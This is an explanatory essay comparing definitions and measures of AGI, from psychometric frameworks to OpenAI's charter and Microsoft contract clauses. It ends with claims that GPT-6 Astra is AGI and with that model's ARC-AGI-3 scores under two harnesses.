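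A separate scale covers autonomy, meaning how much people let a system do by itself. At Level 0, people do everything. At Level 1, the AI is a tool, such as a search engine, and at Level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, such as summarising documents. A Level 3 system collaborates as an equal, a Level 4 system takes the lead while people guide it, and a Level 5 system is a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people don't have to use them. Under this framework, an AGI used only as a tool would still be an AGI, whereas OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of the definition.

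The general column is much vaguer than the percentiles. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks, and they decline to say what share of them a system must pass. They expect that share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They define generality as a range of tasks, which is a matter of degree, but allow it only two values, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five degrees instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify such systems, they did so because they objected to the two-way choice.

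Aguilera Briones raises the more political problem that Google DeepMind wrote the levels and Google builds some of the systems in the grid, yet no outside procedure governs the choice of tests or later revisions.

### What psychologists mean by general intelligence

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single factor lay behind this and called it g, for general intelligence. Statisticians can estimate g by finding the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, g usually accounts for 40% to 60% of that variation.

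The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory arranges mental abilities into three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which items go together. The middle layer contains about sixteen broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and the top layer is g. The theory comes mostly from factor analysis, a family of statistical methods for finding groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. Reasoning is among the broad abilities that correlate most strongly with g, while processing speed correlates less strongly. Most major IQ tests now follow CHC.

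Psychologists accept the correlations but disagree about what causes them. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson suggested that every test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and that scores go together because the samples overlap. Others think that abilities help one another to develop. In either case g could summarise a mind without being a thing inside it, much as a price index summarises prices without setting them. It would still be useful, because g predicts success at school and work fairly well. (Krakauer looks for a similar common factor in the scores of AI models, which is a different exercise from using human abilities as a checklist.)

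CHC theory is limited as a checklist for machines because it rests on factor analysis, which finds only abilities in which people differ. If every adult had some skill equally, that skill would not show up in the correlations, even if nobody could think without it.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns CHC theory into a scoring system. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory. The paper defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, on ten broad abilities, each worth ten points out of a hundred.

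| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem about a sequence of numbers | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
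| Long-term memory storage | Recall the subject of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has been rotated | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

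Each ability's ten points are divided among narrower skills. For on-the-spot reasoning, induction gets four points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs get two each, and planning and adaptation get one each. Adaptation means working out an unstated rule from feedback, as in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the examiner says only whether each card is in the right pile. Adaptation is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence, and it is worth one point in a hundred, which GPT-5 did not get.

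The tasks are specifications with a few sample questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this approach over a fixed set of automatically graded questions, which usually fails to cover the whole ability it is meant to test. Developers also sometimes train models on questions very similar to those in a test, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions to catch models that have only memorised the answers. Some questions are traps, such as one about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. Neither model earned any of the four points for avoiding invented facts.

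GPT-5's score of 57% is the share of the available points it earned. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57% as intelligent as a person, or that it beat 57% of people. A score of 100% is harder to reach than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree would not be enough.

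The most striking result is the scores of zero for long-term memory storage. The models had acquired a great deal of knowledge in training, but it stayed fixed afterwards. They could use new information while it was in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, but they could not learn somebody's name on Monday and recall it on Tuesday. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia.

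Developers work around the problem by giving models very long context windows or letting them search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts require a lot of computation and will not work for tasks that build up over weeks, and that search tools find facts but don't give the model experience of its own. These are reasonable objections to the methods of 2025, but people also rely on external records such as diaries and files.

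The scores are now rather old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Before the release of GPT-6, Todd expected GPT-5.4 with a suitable harness to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100% on every ability.

### What the average assumes

Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues would take the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, which is 90%. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the scores' product, so a single zero makes it zero. The harmonic mean, which is calculated from the scores' reciprocals, gives an even lower result than the geometric mean when one score is low but above zero. The strictest rule is to report only the lowest score.

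| Score on the tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63.1% | 9.2% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79.4% | 52.6% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93.3% | 90.9% | 50% |

The arithmetic mean assumes that abilities can compensate for one another, so that ten extra points in mathematics make up for ten missing points in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system should not count as general if it fails completely at something essential. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, a comparison that does not support simply adding the scores. They also warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

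Fourati prefers not to choose between the means. He uses a formula with an adjustable exponent, p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

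This method handles zeros poorly. In the table, raising the tenth score from 0% to 1% lifts the geometric mean from 0% to 63%, yet few graders could reliably distinguish those two scores. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 instead of 0%. The result depends on the number chosen. Fourati gives it as one millionth, which produces about 10% on his 0-to-100 scale. A number a hundred times larger produces roughly the 16% he reports.

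Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, Chollet's second set of grid puzzles. GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%, closer to the 24% it gets on his measure than to the 58% he uses as its arithmetic mean. This is weak evidence, because there is no particular reason for percentages on two different tests to match, and a model can improve at grid puzzles without changing in any other way.

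The strict means can also give the wrong result for some people. A person blind from birth might score zero on visual processing, which would make the geometric mean zero, yet nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. A zero for reasoning would be a much better reason to conclude that. The importance of a gap therefore depends on which ability is missing, and a formula that treats all ten abilities alike cannot account for that.

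Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally. He points out that a slow system can still learn, whereas one that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. He suggests basing the weights partly on how closely each ability follows g in people, and partly on which abilities the others depend on. In his example, reasoning gets 14%, general knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and speed 6%.

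But Reynolds gives memory storage only 7%, less than the 10% it has now, even though its absence was his main complaint. With his weights, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 64%, and the system with nine perfect scores and no memory storage would get 93%. He calls the weights provisional and wants testers to report both totals. Still, the example shows that weights based on differences between people can hide the gap that worries him in machines, because human adults vary in how well they store memories but very few store none.

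His other criticism is more convincing. Hendrycks and colleagues score a system once, so they could not tell whether it would do as well on similar problems the next day. Reynolds proposes testing again after a delay and under altered conditions, such as without search tools. He would check whether the system keeps the same strengths and weaknesses, remembers what it was taught, and makes fewer mistakes with repeated attempts.

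### A profile instead of a total

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose authors again include Morris and Legg. The paper lists ten "cognitive faculties". Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list omits speed, which Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of the total. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed separately, because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking.

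They propose a protocol with three stages. In the first, testers give the AI a broad set of tasks that test each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers, and should vary in format and difficulty. An independent party should check the tasks and the results.

Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people. They propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school (high school in the United States).

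Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. They report ten percentiles, each with an estimate of its uncertainty, and no overall score. This avoids having to choose how to average across faculties, although someone still has to combine the tasks within each one.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the people it beats at reasoning may not be the same people it beats at social cognition. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be below the median on all of them. Spearman's correlations make such people more common. If scores were bell-shaped and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, g would account for about 55% of the variation, and one person in eleven would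 be below the median on all ten. A system slightly above the median on every faculty would therefore have more even abilities than most people, but would beat relatively few of them on all ten.

Nobody can run the full protocol yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good existing tests are public. To help fill the gaps, Google announced a competition on Kaggle, a website for data scientists, to design tests for five abilities (*Measuring progress toward AGI*).

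### Which people?

The choice of comparison group can reverse a result. A program that translates Welsh badly would outperform nearly everyone in most random samples of adults, because few people know any Welsh. Under the rule in *Levels of AGI*, it would be compared only with people who can translate Welsh, and would rank near the bottom. Someone must still decide how much Welsh a person needs to know to be included in the group, since admitting beginners would lower the median.

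Todd prefers the comparison with skilled people because employers hire specialists, not random members of the public. That makes sense for predicting how AI will affect jobs, but it sets a standard that no individual meets. A Competent AGI would have to be at least as good as the median programmer at programming, the median translator at translation, and so on for most mental tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid this standard because they want to capture what one well-educated person can do, not the combined knowledge of all well-educated people.

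*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that the idea of human-level intelligence fails whichever people are chosen as the standard. People differ in culture, education and access to tools, so there is no single human standard. Humans also aren't general in any formal sense, since they are good at what their surroundings have prepared them for and bad at, say, arithmetic with very large numbers.

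Burnell and colleagues have a fair answer to the first objection, because testing a stated sample of people on stated tasks sets a definite standard, even if another sample would have set a different one. They have less of an answer to the second, which resembles Goertzel and Pennachin's old complaint about an uneven yardstick. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human abilities may not matter in machines and that machines will have abilities with no human equivalent, and they call their list a starting point.

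### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A test can be valid in this sense for people but not for machines, as GPT-4's reading and writing scores show. It got no credit for recognising letters and filling in missing ones, but two of the three points for reading comprehension and all three for writing. A person who could not recognise letters would be unable to read. GPT-4 could read because language models receive text in chunks, often whole words, and do not need to identify the letters inside them. Its failure on the letter test therefore shows a real weakness, but not the inability to read that it would show in a child.

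The same problem can make a machine look better than it is. Repeating a list of digits is hard for people because they have to hold it in mind. A language model still has the list in its context window and can copy it.

Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers would have to check whether psychological tests suited computers before using them. Hendrycks and colleagues address this kind of worry by testing many narrow abilities directly, so that a strength in one is less likely to hide a weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues use varied formats and private questions. These precautions help prevent a system from scoring well because it memorised the answers or happened to suit one format, but they do not prove that a faculty that matters in people also matters in machines. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how scores on each faculty relate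 to performance in real tasks.

Burnell and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure what the model itself can remember, which they think a search tool hides. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because developers often do not disclose which parts of the system are the model. A model that failed a memory test could then pass it with a harness that stored good notes. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a system with internet access can answer history questions without remembering any history, so they require at least that human participants get the same tools. As a reader commented under Todd's essay, this makes the human standard depend on the tools, since a mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without them, and even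 more with mathematical software.

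## What does AGI mean in company charters, contracts and marketing?

OpenAI's definition of AGI began as part of a mission statement. For almost seven years, the company's agreements with Microsoft relied on a definition of the term to determine what Microsoft could sell and, later, how long OpenAI had to share its revenue. OpenAI therefore had less freedom to change its definition than Burnell and colleagues, who can revise their list of faculties whenever somebody finds a better one.

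### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and its launch announcement used the phrase "advanced digital intelligence". The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of court exhibits, dates the company's charter to 9 April 2018. In the charter, OpenAI promises to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This wording was not adopted immediately, even inside the company. Nine days after the charter's date, Clark (2018), then OpenAI's director of strategy and communications, told Congress that the goal was for "powerful artificial intelligence" to benefit humanity.

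The charter also committed OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI would therefore have to forecast when a rival would meet the definition of AGI, which is harder than recognising afterwards that it had.

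The definition sounds measurable, but "most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs or most of the value. Suppose that an economy has 100 workers:

| Work | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 60 | $30,000 | $1.8 million |
| Office work | 30 | $80,000 | $2.4 million |
| Research | 10 | $180,000 | $1.8 million |

An AI that outperforms people at office work and research, but can't look after anyone, covers 40% of the jobs and 70% of the pay. It qualifies as AGI if work is measured by its value, but not if it is measured by the number of jobs. If the AI does this work for a sixth of the old price, office work and research are worth $0.7 million out of $2.5 million, or 28%, and the same AI no longer qualifies by value either. To avoid this, the definition would have to specify the date of the prices it uses. It would also need a rule for unpaid work, such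 as bringing up one's own children, which is valuable but has no price.

The word "humans" in the charter is also unclear, because it could mean the average worker or the best one. Morris and colleagues read it as the 99th percentile of skilled adults, a much higher standard than most employers set. Reuters' 2026 commentary *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* describes the test as outperforming most humans, but in the charter "most" applies to the work.

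Reuters also asks whether anyone can check the claim if the system has not been put to work, or if legal or ethical objections slow its use. An AI might diagnose illnesses better than doctors but be legally barred from treating patients. It would outperform them if ability is enough, but not if it must actually do the job. Ability seems the more natural reading, since otherwise a change in the law could create or abolish AGI, but ability is harder to prove.

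### Technology short of AGI

To raise money, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, with a cap on what investors could earn. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever explained the new structure and repeated the charter's definition, but wrote "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems". A term sheet from August 2018 had already advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". This unusual sales pitch warned investors that they might never be paid, while suggesting that they could help create something that made payment unimportant.

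Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Fortune (2019) also reported that the licensing was limited to pre-AGI technologies, and quoted Greg Brockman, who said that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. Microsoft's press release (2019) did not mention this limit and referred only to "new AI technologies".

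Under the published terms, OpenAI could have kept any AGI it built, and Microsoft would have had a claim only to earlier technology. Reuters thinks this was probably an easy concession for Microsoft at the time. AGI seemed remote, and some of the $1 billion was likely to return to Microsoft as payment for cloud computing.

Neither announcement gave the contract's definition of AGI. The definition became public in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he co-founded, of betraying its charitable mission. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement used the charter's wording almost exactly. The contract therefore had the same ambiguities as the charter.

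OpenAI's announcement, which Brockman wrote, had meanwhile described AGI differently to the public. An AGI would master more fields than any one person, each "to the world-expert level", as though it combined the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. A system slightly better than the average employee at most jobs could satisfy the contract but fall well short of this description, while a system with expert skill in many fields that could not drive a lorry or clean a hotel room might fit the description without satisfying the contract.

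### A hundred billion dollars

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023 under a new agreement, whose definition of AGI is publicly known only from press reports. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes the main report, which The Information published in December 2024. According to that report, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the same report but presents the profits as an extra condition on top of the charter's test. The difference could matter because a very profitable narrow system might pass a test of profits alone.

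The profit test does not work as an account of intelligence. A brilliant machine would earn little if a rival gave away an equally good one, and many companies have made enormous profits without AI. But the test makes sense as protection for investors, because it meant that OpenAI could not use AGI to cut them off until its technology could earn enough to pay them in full. Testimony at Musk's trial fits this reading. GeekWire reported that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, which would account for most of the $100 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the figure as a target.

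OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, lists the cap on returns among the features meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Under the reported terms, the cap later became a measure of machine intelligence as well.

The profit test favoured Microsoft. Under the 2019 wording, OpenAI could have claimed AGI as soon as it had a plausible case. Under the reported 2023 wording, it needed systems capable of earning about $100 billion, at a time when it was losing money and, according to The Decoder, expected no annual profit until 2029. According to a footnote in the Microsoft memo, the company's return would also rise by 20% a year from 2025, roughly doubling in four years. If the AGI threshold rose too, OpenAI would have needed to show greater earning capacity the longer it took. The word "ability" also left room for dispute, because it let the test rest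 on a forecast of profits rather than on profits already earned.

### A panel of experts, and then no clause

The companies published more of the terms when they restructured their partnership in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. OpenAI (2025) set out what depended on the result:

| Subject | Until the panel verifies AGI | Afterwards |
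|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and products | Microsoft has exclusive rights | Microsoft has rights through 2032, but they are not exclusive |
| Access to the models for other companies' software | Only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Azure's exclusivity ends |
| Confidential research methods | Microsoft has rights through 2030 at the latest | Microsoft's rights end |
| OpenAI's revenue | OpenAI shares it with Microsoft | The sharing agreement ends |

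The arrival of AGI was now much less of a threat to Microsoft, which would keep using OpenAI's models afterward. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. It would still lose its exclusivity and its share of revenue when AGI was declared, which gave it a reason to want a late declaration and OpenAI a reason to want an early one. But Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, so it would benefit from anything that made OpenAI more valuable, and this must have reduced the conflict of interest somewhat.

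The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticized the companies for not saying who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. According to GeekWire, the restructuring also removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. The reported 2023 test relied on the maximum profits due to investors, so removing the caps left it without a figure. The companies may have kept the old figure or written a new test, but they announced neither.

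In February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding from investors including Amazon, one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their own arrangements still stood. They wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same, but they did not give the definition.

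The arrangement lasted two more months, until OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement on 27 April. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

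Declaring AGI would therefore no longer release OpenAI from its payments. In return, OpenAI got a cap on the total and the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors. The announcement did not state the cap, but The Information reported it as $38 billion, according to GeekWire. Reuters puts OpenAI's payments at about 20% of its revenue. If both figures are right and the cap covers only future payments, OpenAI would reach it after another $190 billion in revenue. Microsoft lost its exclusivity but could now count on the payments. Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share* (2026) quotes the financial analyst Dan Ives, who thought the deal put OpenAI on a strong path towards going public.

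Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. That seems right for the payments and the main licence, but it is an inference, since the term "AGI" does not appear in the April announcement. OpenAI also did not say what had happened to two October terms that also depended on AGI. One was Microsoft's right to OpenAI's research methods. The other set thresholds on computing power for any AGI that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology.

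### Other names for the goal

Outside its contracts, OpenAI has defined AGI fairly loosely. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out both autonomy and economic value. In a court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) describes AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans" but doesn't specify at which tasks, so the description, read literally, would include a chess computer.

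In July 2024, OpenAI shared an internal five-stage scale with Bloomberg. The newsletter enlightenedspectator lists the first four stages as chatbots, reasoners that solve problems at a human level, agents that take actions, and innovators that help with invention. At the fifth stage, AI does the work of a whole organisation. According to Fortune (2024), it was unclear which stage counted as AGI or where superintelligence fitted in, and Google DeepMind's levels were very different. DeepMind's levels grade performance, whereas OpenAI's stages are kinds of product or activity, and a system could be a mediocre agent without ever having been a good reasoner.

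Of the large companies, Google DeepMind has published the most work on making AGI measurable, including the two frameworks by Morris, Burnell and their colleagues. Other companies have moved away from the term. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI", and *OpenAI has an AGI problem* quotes his prediction that it could arrive "as early as 2026". He means a system that is cleverer than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and can work unsupervised for days or weeks, which is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI. In 2025 Meta named its main AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, after a goal beyond AGI.

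Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been especially inconsistent. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". In August he called AGI "not a super useful term". Later that year, The Decoder reported, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set the goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would define what that meant when the time came, instead of trying to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". Reuters reported that Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", but that people had hardly noticed and the world had not changed much. He then told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing", which suggests that it had not yet been built.

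If AGI means something different each time, these remarks are compatible and Altman's complaint about the term is reasonable. An automated researcher is a somewhat clearer goal, because people can check whether it produces research. But postponing the definition until 2028 removes much of that advantage, since OpenAI will know by then what it has built.

### What a contract needs from a definition

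Reuters compares the AGI clause to catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass the risk of rare disasters to investors. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in a legal fight over what their agreement covered. Later bonds have tended to use triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Similarly, in a merger between drug companies, the buyer may owe an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date.

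Wind speed is a crude guide to storm damage, but it works in a contract because both sides can see the reading and neither can change it. In an experiment, it matters more that the measure tracks the ability in question, even if applying it takes a lot of expert judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities would be a poor trigger for a payment, because two competent graders can arrive at different totals. The $100 billion profit threshold would be useless in a laboratory, because researchers could not tell whether a rise in profits came from a better model or from higher prices.

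A fundraising pitch needs much less precision than a charter or a contract. It has to describe a goal big enough to justify years of losses, and vagueness may even help, because an investor who wants to automate offices and one who wants to cure cancer can both put money into "AGI". OpenAI's charter definition has had to serve as a mission, a pitch and a contract term. It has worked reasonably well as a mission and a pitch, but less well as a contract term.

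An expert panel is a sensible remedy for a vague contract only if the experts know what they are supposed to decide. A court might not have done any better. AGI is part of the mission that Musk accuses OpenAI of betraying, but The Information noted on the day of closing arguments that the trial had barely discussed the concept directly. The judge had told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and that the question was whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

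### Have companies bent the term to suit themselves?

If companies simply defined AGI to suit their interests, OpenAI should have tried to declare it early and Microsoft should have resisted. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, roughly fit this prediction in February 2025, when he dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "benchmark hacking" and suggested that the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10% a year. Under that test, Microsoft would have kept its rights for a very long time. But he may also have meant it, and many people with no stake in the matter distrust self-declared milestones.

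Microsoft's own researchers were an exception to this pattern in 2023. They wrote that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI, even though a completed AGI would have fallen outside their employer's licence. Their statement helped Musk, who runs companies that compete with OpenAI. In a complaint that HackerNoon reprinted, he quoted it to support his claim that OpenAI had already reached the threshold of AGI and was obliged to develop it for humanity's benefit. This overstated the researchers' claim, since they had called GPT-4 incomplete. In March 2026, Musk announced that Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI.

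OpenAI had the strongest reason to announce AGI, at least until the 2023 agreement, but did not do so. Altman did say "we built AGI" on a podcast, but the joint statement a few months later still treated the contractual question as open. OpenAI's looser wordings also seem better explained by careless drafting than by calculation. The one in its court filing would, if anything, have helped Musk, because AI "with the ability to outperform humans" is easier to find than AI that outperforms them at most valuable work.

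OpenAI also gave up definitions that favoured it, and got something in return each time. In 2023 it reportedly accepted the profit threshold in return for money. In 2025 it gave up the final say on whether AGI had been reached, in return for freer terms. In 2026 it gave up the link between AGI and its payments, in return for a cap on those payments and more customers. A right to stop paying when AGI arrives is worth little if the other side will dispute that it has arrived, and a company preparing to sell shares has good reason to swap that right for a fixed limit. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop when AGI is reached. Reuters reported, citing The Information, that part of Amazon's investment may depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. If so, the definition could still be worth a lot of money to OpenAI, since achieving AGI would release that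 part of the investment.

The cynics have a better case in the charter's promise to help a rival that got close to AGI first. On 26 April 2026, the day before the amended Microsoft agreement, Altman published new principles. According to *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), they leave out the promise and mention AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the charter. Nobody paid OpenAI to drop the promise, and by then OpenAI had several rivals that might have asked it to keep the promise.

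On the whole, OpenAI and Microsoft bargained over the definition of AGI and changed the wording when one of them could get enough in return. There is less evidence that either company twisted the term to gain an advantage under a contract it had already signed. When Brockman said in September 2026 that he thought AGI had arrived, this made no difference to what OpenAI owed Microsoft because of the terms set in April.

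## Has AGI arrived? One model judged by several definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch briefing, Greg Brockman told reporters that people might look back in a couple of years and decide that AGI was created around this time, adding, "I think it might be about this model". He left users to judge for themselves and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report that Siegler quotes.

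He was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he guessed that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross "most people's AGI threshold". His colleagues gave different answers, some of which appear in Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI. About a week before Brockman's briefing, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not quite there but would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI by the end of the year. Around the same time, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there.

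Jensen Huang was blunter, posting "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, crediting Astra and promising 400,000 more NVIDIA processors. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution on the same day. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, as the headline of TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* suggests. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant an AI able to create a company worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) found no mention of that standard in the September post, and an analyst told the magazine that Astra could meet it in theory but that the idea was hypothetical until somebody saw such a company. The closest example in Huxiu's essay is a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind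 on the rent and approved staff leave without much thought, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, though nearly all of that period came before Astra's release.

Since neither man named a test or a threshold in September, anyone who wants to check their claim has to borrow somebody else's.

### Learning unfamiliar games

The strongest evidence in their favour comes from ARC-AGI-3, the collection of small video games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two different harnesses.

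A game takes many separate requests to the model. With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes, and the rest of its reasoning is lost. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

The foundation ran Astra at six settings, which control how much reasoning it does before it acts:

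| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different rows, but this makes little difference. Astra did far better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at any setting without it. Its main problem in the standard harness therefore seems to have been losing track of what it had already worked out, which extra reasoning only partly made up for.

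Which score to use is debatable. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra fell well short of that. But the people who set the human baseline did not have to restart from their own notes before each move, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions they played under. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also states that the company's settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in its network or on a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it behaves like something that can learn, so on his view 99.9% is the relevant score.

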